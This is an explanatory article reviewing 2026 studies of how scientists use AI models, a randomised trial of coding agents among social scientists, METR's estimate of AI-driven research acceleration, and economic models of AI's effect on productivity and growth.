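In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use its models.

| Company | Usage records | Most common uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 million Gemini interactions, from which classifiers picked out scientific work | General analysis, coding, preparing manuscripts |
| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions with Claude, August and September | Data analysis, writing |
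| OpenAI | Over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists | Reading, writing |

All three companies also sell products for scientists, as Torres (2026) points out in *No. 024* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, so they benefit if AI looks useful. Each mainly has data on its own customers, and a record of a request doesn't show whether the answer led to any result. But outsiders have no comparable data, and the studies include findings that don't make the products look good.

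*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a Google study in collaboration with Google DeepMind and MIT, includes a survey of more than 600 scientists and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models, such as AlphaFold. Scientists use language models for general work and specialised models for predictions and simulated data in their own field, so the two kinds of AI mostly complement each other. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. On average, they reported saving just under 7 hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

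Someone who can do 40 hours of work in 33 can do 21% more in the same time. If all research became 21% more productive, with β at 3, knowledge would eventually be 6.6% above its old path. This figure is generous because it assumes that the scientists' own estimates in the survey are accurate and that they spend the saved hours on whatever limits research. The same scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent substantial time checking AI output.

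Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) found a similar imbalance. The 528 researchers it surveyed ranked generating ideas and collecting data as most important to their results, but they used Claude relatively little for either. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary version of Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, a version that writes and runs programs. Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Benjamin Jones, who developed the bottleneck model of research, was one of the study's lead authors.

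AI's capabilities partly explain why researchers use it more for some tasks than others. The Anthropic team had a language model score how well AI could, in theory, perform each research task. For the highest-scoring fifth of tasks, the share of Claude use was two to four times the share of researchers' working time, according to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026). Researchers hardly used Claude for the lowest-scoring fifth, which included most physical work.

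OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) has the most detail on research ideas. It found that scientists exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to criticise or refine it. After about a third of requests, they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' view that people still supply much of the judgement, although AI already has some influence on which questions scientists consider.

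Ninety-eight percent of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is not surprising. Their most common reason was faster completion of research tasks.

### Anthropic's scenarios for faster research

Anthropic's study also estimates how much research output could rise, using a model in which slow tasks limit the benefit of fast ones. With AI's current abilities, output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. If AI did all the non-physical work, output in those two fields would rise up to 15- or 16-fold. In chemistry and biology it would rise only three- to fourfold, because people would still have to do the laboratory work.

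A rough calculation gives the share of slow work that such limits imply. Suppose AI makes all the other tasks instantaneous, the elasticity of substitution is one half, and nobody moves to the slow tasks. A 15-fold limit then implies that the slow tasks were originally about 7% of the work, and a three- to fourfold limit implies 25% to 33%. If all the freed people and money could move to the slow tasks, the same limits would imply about 26% and 50% to 58%.

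The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The doubling is what AI's current abilities would allow, and the estimate of those abilities comes partly from a language model. More research output also does not necessarily mean more growth. With β at 3, even a 15-fold rise in research productivity across the whole economy would eventually multiply knowledge by about 2.5, and the 15-fold scenario covers only the fields that need the least physical work.

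### A randomised trial with social scientists

Usage records cannot show how much the same people would have achieved without AI. To find out, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran a randomised trial of coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct analysis code with little supervision. They reported the results in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026).

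*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal 2026) describes an experiment with 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada, recruited starting in March 2026. The research team separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents regularly. It divided the other 960 at random, department by department. Of these, 400 received a tutorial and two months of free access to Claude Code, worth about $200, and 560 served as the control group. The team registered its outcome measures in advance and surveyed everyone again after three and six months. In the group given access, 82% answered the last survey, compared with 79% of the control group.

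| Outcome after six months | Free access, compared with control group | Early adopters, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers posted or submitted | +3.5% (95% range −6.4% to +14.5%) | +27% |
| Quality of papers, in standard deviations | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Effort the papers would once have needed, in standard deviations | +0.05 | +0.24 |

The paper count includes public working papers and journal submissions and resubmissions. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the quality of papers that participants shared and estimated how much effort a capable team would have needed to produce them with pre-2023 tools. Participants reported their own projects and papers, and those with free access may have been more eager to report new projects.

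The trial found no statistically significant effect on papers, but it does not rule one out. The range of estimates includes a 14% increase, as large as the increase in projects. Six months is also a short time in social science. Someone who started a project in April might still be collecting data in October, so the additional projects may yet become papers.

They may also get stuck. Song (2026), in a Korean account of the trial for the news site Wikitree, gives the researchers' own views of what slows them down. Among those who did not use coding agents, 56% called access to data a moderate or major constraint and 49% said the same of writing, but only 34% named data cleaning and coding. The free access mostly affected the work that fewer people had complained about:

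| Share using AI for each task in a recent paper | Free access | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis and coding | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

The two groups hardly differed in their use of AI for ideas or research design. Of those with free access, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write. Song also reports that free access raised the number of papers by 23.6% among people who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial. A bottleneck model predicts this pattern, since faster coding should help most where coding takes up most of the time. However, the team had not planned this comparison in advance, and anyone who compares enough subgroups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

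Lyttelton and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's design may have limited what people tried. It runs in a text terminal, which encourages people to use it for programming more than for finding a data set or drafting a discussion. If so, training or a different design could extend the benefit to other stages of research.

### Take-up and early adopters

The trial measured the effect of offering Claude Code, and many of the people offered it used it little. After six months, 46% of those given free access used coding agents regularly, compared with 27% of the control group. The control group was catching up because agents were spreading anyway. Regular use among the social scientists surveyed doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October.

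The offer therefore turned only about one person in five into a regular user. If it helped nobody else, the 3.5% increase in papers would mean an increase of about 18% for each person whose habits changed, with a range from a fall of about a third to a rise of about three-quarters. This adjustment is crude, because some people probably benefited for two months and then stopped, but the effect of using an agent is clearly much more uncertain than the effect of being offered one.

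Zheng (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the team's more careful calculation, which is based on hours of use. Free access increased use by about 0.9 hours a day, and about 3 extra hours a day were associated with one more project started in six months, or several hundred hours of use per additional project. Much of that time presumably went into projects that people would have started anyway.

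After the free months, 31% of the group given access paid for their own subscription, compared with 14% of the control group. Those who paid evidently found the tool worth the money, perhaps because it made their work more pleasant or because they expected it to lead to papers later.

Early adopters, who had chosen to use coding agents, did much better than either group. Lyttelton and colleagues take the gap as evidence that more productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. Their survey from before the trial, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), found that 39% of economists used agents but only 4% of education researchers did. Researchers with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. Users posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage, but did not submit more papers to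 journals.

Selection probably explains much of this advantage. The trial cannot establish how much, because the early adopters' 27% lead in papers is well within the adjusted range for people who became regular users. Early adopters also had more time to learn to use AI, and they used it for more stages of research. A university that bought everyone a subscription would still probably see papers increase by less than 27%.

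Anthropic had an interest in the result. According to Song, MIT's business school paid for the trial, while Anthropic provided the subscriptions and the computing for the analysis. Massenkoff works at Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study. An Anthropic model also graded the papers. The registered design limits how much this involvement could have influenced the main results, which were not very favorable to the product.

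### AI companies' own research

AI research should benefit from AI sooner than most fields because its experiments run on computers, many of its results come with a score, and its staff can use new models first. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 of the company's employees.

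Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores for Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

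METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. On that estimate, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.3 times on the broader comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

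Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in a private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97.

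Measured progress is slower than the amount of code and people's sense of their own speed would suggest:

| Measure | Multiple of earlier level or of working without AI |
|---|---|
| Code that a typical Anthropic engineer added per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Speed at work, median of 349 technical workers in early 2026 | 3 |
| Speed-up that heavy users at Anthropic reported in late 2025, median | 2 |
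| Value of work, medians from the same 349 workers | 1.4 to 2 |
| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), which says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. A discussion of a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, shows why the figure is hard to interpret. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and useful code still required as much of that work, their output of useful code could at most double. An eightfold increase means that each line now requires less of that other work, or that much of the additional code is worth little.

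The two answers from the 349 workers come from a METR survey, which *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) summarises. On releasing the survey in May 2026, METR explained that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. Such tasks increase measured speed without adding much value. A social scientist who runs ten more robustness checks because they have become easy may likewise gain more in speed than in value.

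Self-reports have other weaknesses. The figures from late 2025 cover heavy users of one model, and wunan, who highlighted them on LessWrong, quoted a researcher who suspected they were inflated. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR judged that a later staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Trials have also become difficult. METR reported in February 2026 that its latest experiment with software developers was unreliable, mainly because more of them refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thought the experiment probably understated the speed-up, since those who refuse may well be the people AI helps most.

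METR's estimate is still the best evidence that AI can substantially speed up a field of research. It is consistent with the social science trial, since Anthropic's staff use AI for far more of their work and rarely have to wait for a survey agency or a journal. But the index measures progress on tasks with clear answers, and AI research is likely to be fastest on those tasks.

### Quality, crowded topics and peer review

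More projects and papers add to knowledge only if they are correct and cover something new. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested the correctness of AI agents' work by having them repeat the analyses in 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the estimated effects had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. These results are impressive for a cheap first check of published work, but not good enough for a researcher to accept an agent's analysis unread, because a wrong sign reverses the conclusion.

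Writing also needs checking. Torres describes work by researchers at Princeton and the University of California, San Diego, in which AI was supposed to correct only the grammar of people's essays. Its edits increased the number of essays that took a neutral position by nearly 70%. Scientific papers differ from essays, but a similar change in a discussion section could make a definite claim vague without the author noticing.

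AI may also draw researchers towards the same topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics that was about 4.6% narrower. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older forms of AI, and the difference in output has the same selection problem as the early adopters' lead in the trial. The range is probably narrower because AI works best where data are plentiful, which tends to be where many researchers already work.

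The scientists in Google's survey also reported a shift towards safer questions, but more insights from other fields. A slightly narrower range of topics would do little harm if researchers made much faster progress on each. The narrowing would do more harm in a model such as Weitzman's, where new ideas come from combining old ones, because fewer unusual ideas today would leave less to combine later.

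In the survey before the trial, 88% of social scientists gave a score above 5 out of 10 when asked whether AI makes researchers more productive at writing publishable papers. But 70% were less optimistic about its effect on social science as a whole than on paper writing. Lyttelton and colleagues suggest that respondents may fear congestion, selective reporting and more cautious research.

Congestion would probably appear first in peer review. Each additional manuscript needs an editor and usually two or three reviewers, who are the same people now starting more projects of their own. Agents like those Kohler and colleagues tested could take over some of the checking of code and calculations. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the question was worth asking, and the social science trial provides no evidence that AI has left them more time for that.

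## 2025 to 2026: Economy-wide models and the productivity figures

Faster research raises GDP only after firms use the results, and production has bottlenecks of its own. Several groups of economists have therefore modelled AI's effects on research and production together. Their results range from incomes a few per cent above trend in 2040 to a singularity within six years.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

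In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford base their forecasts on the record of past automation. They use a version of the task model in which productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, people get better at theirs, or something else improves, such as the quality of goods.

They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks machines had taken over, because official statistics do not record this. For each sector, the tool listed a hundred or more tasks that were essential in the past and still are, then estimated how far firms had automated each one in every decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

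A firm in this model switches to a machine at the moment the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, every machine starts out as a so-so machine. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do:

TFP growth = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year

The 0.35 is capital's share of income, and the 3.6 is how many percentage points faster machines' productivity grew each year than people's. The −0.1 covers people's own improvement and everything else. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950 but had kept buying better machines for the tasks already automated, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then. The tasks left to people would have held it back.

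These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation had been half as fast, the 3.6-point gap could have been as small as 0.1 points, and automation might explain hardly any growth. The March 2026 version of the paper gives no margin of error for ChatGPT's answers, though Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to find one.

### Why growth accelerates so slowly

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with β set to 3. In their model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it is automated to the same extent. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and a fixed share of the extra output pays for more research. A 1% rise in ideas eventually raises output by about 2.86%, which pays for 2.86% more research. With β at 3, that research yields 2.86/3, or 0.95%, more ideas.

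This loop is almost strong enough to sustain itself, but it works slowly because research spending rises only in line with output. If the economy is 10% larger, the stock of ideas grows by 1.1% a year instead of 1%. Faster automation also adds less to growth than one might expect. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the main assumption, raising growth by one percentage point requires machines to take over 0.7% of the remaining tasks each year on top of the present 1.7%.

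Growth therefore reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes are about 3% above their old trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060, so the acceleration adds an average of 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in the first two decades and just under 0.5 in the next two. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti gave the more widely quoted figures of 4% and 19%. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) showed 4% and 15%. The revisions hardly change the 2040 figure, but they show that the later figures are sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

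Long-run growth depends on whether people will always have to do some tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, but if machines can do everything, growth explodes. The two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from several decades of growth data which one the economy was on.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, which means the economy has not been on that path so far.

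Some data support the low elasticity. Computers became much cheaper after 2000, but their share of US business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Neither piece of evidence establishes the specific value of 0.3.

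Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links explain most of the disagreement between the two camps. One optimistic reply is Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030. The elasticity would then matter much less, because the slow tasks would no longer depend on human labour.

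This is a fair challenge to the model, since its data on automation mostly end before AI agents existed. But the forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress in cognitive work will extend to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will probably need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

### What free cognitive work would be worth

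Charles Jones uses a simpler calculation to explain why even astonishing AI might have a limited effect. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and he supposes that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Cognitive work is then a third of GDP. With an elasticity of one half, and with output and both kinds of task starting at 1,

output = 1 / ( (1/3)/X₁ + (2/3)/X₂ )

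where X₁ is the amount of cognitive work and X₂ the amount of everything else. If AI makes cognitive work unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/(2/3) = 1.5, a gain of 50%. For any share s of GDP and any elasticity λ below one, output is multiplied by

( 1/(1−s) )^( λ/(1−λ) )

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. For cognitive work, lowering the elasticity from one half to 0.3 reduces the gain from 50% to 19%.

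Thinking Aides' *The Compounding Fail* quotes a summary of Jones's 2026 essay in which cognitive automation raises GDP by roughly 50% over a decade, although the formula contains no dates. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published essay puts the gain at 19% and cognitive labour at half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for half of GDP if the elasticity is 0.2.

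The calculation assumes that displaced workers produce nothing and that the rest of the economy gets no additional machines. The next table relaxes these assumptions one after the other. It assumes that the remaining two-thirds of GDP comes half from human work and half from capital, and that displaced workers are as good at the remaining jobs as the people already doing them.

| If cognitive work becomes unlimited and free | Gain in output, elasticity 0.5 | Gain in output, elasticity 0.3 |
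|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 50% | 19% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 100% | 48% |
| They move, and capital also grows in line with output | 300% | 169% |

The result in the last row would take decades to reach, because accountants would have to retrain as electricians and investors would have to pay for the buildings and equipment. It is still a better guide to the long run than 19% or 50%.

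### Restrepo's economy without human bottlenecks

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo considers a world in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for unlimited growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and economic growth comes to depend on how fast computing power grows. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

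As Bara (2025) summarises in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of income approaches zero. The definition of bottleneck work also implies that if unlimited growth requires research, machines must eventually do that research, so a shortage of human scientists cannot limit growth for ever. This result describes the long run and gives no reason to expect automated science within ten years.

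Bara objects that physical tasks may resist automation. Moravec's paradox is that machines are often bad at things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, and good at things people find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 12 years and physical work after 92.

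The dates are unreliable because Bara treats a per-second estimate of the world's AI computing capacity as an annual total. This error doesn't affect the 80-year gap between the dates, which depends only on the ten-million-fold difference and the growth of computing power. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink to 23 years.

If machines could never do some essential physical tasks, labour would keep a share of income permanently, but growth could still be fast. Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one, so if physical tasks have half the weight and computing power grows 20% a year, output still grows about 10% a year. With an elasticity below one, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. The objection to forecasts of rapid growth is therefore much stronger when tasks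 are hard to substitute for one another.

### When progress in one field speeds up another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth could be far faster in a model where research fields help one another. Better software and better chips each speed up research on the other, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields lead to a singularity within six years.

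A small example shows how 5% could make the difference. Suppose AI does all software research, and how much it can do depends on the quality of its software and chips. Let β for software be 1.25, an illustrative value. A 1% increase in AI research effort then eventually improves software by 0.8% (1% divided by 1.25), so software alone cannot sustain an explosion.

For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 0.2. If AI does 5% of chip research and the elasticity between tasks is one, the same 1% increase in effort improves chips by 0.05/0.2, or 0.25%. The two improvements together add 1.05% to AI's research effort, which is more than the 1% that produced them, so each round of the loop is larger than the last. An economy-wide β of 3 is an average over very different fields, so it can hide a loop like this.

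With an elasticity below one, automating a fixed 5% of chip research would not be enough to cause the explosion, since the tasks people still do would soon hold up the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Bazzichi and colleagues present this as the main contrast with Jones and Tonetti.

In Aghion and colleagues' research equation, research effort grows 20% a year if machines take over about 9% of the remaining research tasks each year, assuming an elasticity of one half, a constant number of researchers and plentiful machines. An explosion would need that pace to keep rising. Jones and Tonetti estimate that past automation ran at 1.7% a year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. AI agents may well exceed both rates in software research, where the work is already digital, but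 it is much less clear that they will in chip factories and biology laboratories.

Another obstacle is that many researchers working at once may not achieve in a month what a few achieve in ten years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could become the more important limit if automation makes research effort grow very quickly. If doubling research effort produces only 1.4 times as many ideas, because AI researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, the feedback in the example falls from 1.05 to about 0.53 and growth no longer explodes. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes no such duplication, which raises its estimate of AI's effect on growth.

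### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, also led a study in which AI research barely affects growth before 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy. Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute, and Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) identifies Korinek as the company's head of transformative AI economic studies.

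The table combines the paper's assumptions and results with the unemployment figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The TFP figures are calculated using Hulten's theorem, which gives only a rough estimate in the extreme scenario.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
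| Cost saving on those tasks | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.2% | +14% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

The modest scenario adds about as much to TFP by 2030 as Acemoglu expected in ten years. GDP rises by more than TFP in all three scenarios because firms invest in more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year in 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% higher, because the economy still needs people for physical work and AI makes everything else cheaper.

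In this model, AI affects innovation through the research budget, which is a fixed share of GDP. When AI raises GDP, research spending rises by the same percentage. In the extreme scenario, the economy does about 32% more research in 2030 than it would have without AI. With β at 2.86 in the model's units, an increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but the gain takes decades to build up, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher.

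New ideas therefore supply only about 2% of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues report that innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios. In the modest and substantial scenarios, research spending rises only as much as GDP does, so innovation's share of the gain must also be small, at most a few per cent. Nearly all the rest comes from cheaper cognitive work and the investment that follows it.

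In the model, AI helps research only as much as it helps the economy in general, so this result has little bearing on AI that is especially good at research. If AI had instead doubled research productivity across the whole economy in mid-2026, and firms used every new idea at once, the same equation would put the stock of ideas about 5% above its old path by 2030. The evidence on social scientists does not suggest a doubling on that scale, though research at AI companies may have come close.

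The model also leaves out a feedback loop central to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas make it possible to automate more tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of the innovation effect as a likely lower bound.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 US adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would save. The median answers produce roughly the substantial scenario. The paper's companion website, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers enter their own assumptions. This makes Anthropic's commercial interest less of a problem, because readers who find the inputs too optimistic can change them, though they can't change the structure of the model.

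### The case against double-digit growth

Dario Amodei did not forecast GDP growth for rich countries in 2024, but in February 2026 he said AI could raise growth to something like 10% to 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They accept that AI's capabilities are growing extremely fast. They suggest 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline but stress that it is not a forecast.

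They recommend asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling incomes in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6%. The exercise is useful because few people have an intuition for compound growth. It does not rule out a tenfold increase, and Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows one.

Their argument is that double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

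- Firms automate quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Buyers exist for the additional output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates R&D, and technology then improves explosively.

The fifth condition is demanding under Korinek and colleagues' equation for ideas. For new ideas alone to raise labour productivity by 10% a year, research effort would first have to rise sixfold. It would then have to grow 29% a year as ideas became harder to find, reaching roughly a hundred times its original level after ten years. In Anthropic's scenarios for scientists, AI that did all the non-physical work in chemistry and biology would raise research output only three- to fourfold.

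Davidson and colleagues would dispute this arithmetic because it treats research as a single activity with an average β. If chip research and software research speed each other up enough, that feedback loop could produce the hundredfold increase. Slow sectors would still hold back the rest of the economy, which is the second half of Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck.

Moll and Imas may also be wrong that growth needs all five conditions. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% in 2030 with hardly any contribution from research, because AI takes over so much cognitive work in a few years. A burst like that ends once little cognitive work is left to take over, so automated R&D matters more for keeping growth high than for reaching 10% in a single year. The scenario also requires firms to adopt AI very quickly, using it for 60% of the work it can affect by 2030, up from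 about 10% in mid-2026.

Moll and Imas have bet money that annual growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% through 2033. Their article makes a stronger claim. Growth of 12% would contradict it, but they would still win the bet.

### Why the productivity figures cannot settle the matter yet

The official figures show no clear break so far. US TFP grew 0.8% in 2025, slightly less than its average of 1.0% a year since 2019. This does not contradict even the extreme scenario, because its large effects come later. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from estimates for mid-2026. AI can affect about 14% of the economy's work, people use it for about a tenth of that, and the productivity gain is 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying these by labour's share of income gives

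0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 to 0.45 = 0.25% to 0.38%

That is the total effect on TFP since 2024, or between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year. Nobody could detect an effect this small in annual data. Average TFP growth differed by 0.4 points between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to language models. Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so even perfect productivity data for 2026 could not distinguish them.

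GDP growth is an even less reliable sign of what AI has done for productivity. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards GDP at once, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Imported chips also count as investment, but statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP rises by less than the amount spent. Part of the capital that US businesses added in 2025 was AI equipment, and its contribution to growth reflects investors' expectations more than what AI has achieved.

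TFP removes most of this effect by subtracting the growth of capital, but it can still be misleading. During an investment boom, firms may run existing factories for longer hours, which can look like better technology. Firms that adopt AI also spend time on training and reorganisation, most of which statisticians do not count as output, so productivity looks worse at first. If AI users are becoming more productive, TFP should eventually rise faster in industries that use AI heavily than in otherwise similar industries. That comparison would be more informative than the national total because a boom in data-centre construction would not produce the same pattern.

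The delay between research and its effect on productivity makes the timing even harder to judge. With the average delay that Jones and Summers assume, much of the effect of any speed-up in discovery that began in 2025 would reach TFP only in the early 2030s.

### Longer lives and other gains outside GDP

Conversable Economist, the blog of an economics editor, suggests that better health from AI-assisted research could matter more to people than the research's effect on growth. GDP includes what patients and insurers pay for a new drug and what people produce if they can work for longer, but not the value of being alive.

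Economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. In his May 2026 talk, Charles Jones used a common US figure of $10 million per life. At that figure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of GDP per person. If AI-assisted medicine cut the average annual risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit would be about $10,000 per person each year, or more than a tenth of GDP per person. By comparison, in Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, AI and other automation raise incomes to only 3% or 4% above trend by 2040.

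The comparison is rough because most of the deaths that new medicines could prevent happen in old age, when people have fewer years left to live. The benefit also depends on clinical trials and on which diseases researchers can treat. But the comparison means that AI could do a great deal of good through science even if Acemoglu's productivity forecast is exactly right.

GDP also excludes much of what people do with AI at home, such as getting free help with a tax form or a child's homework, and Korinek and colleagues leave this out of their scenarios. These uses could be worth a lot to people, although they have little to do with research.

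The value of avoiding death also applies to risks that AI creates. Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can do great damage. An AI system that excels only at software cannot run a factory, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. By the same calculation, a 1% risk of death from AI would cost each person the equivalent of $100,000, and GDP would not reflect that cost unless the disaster happened.
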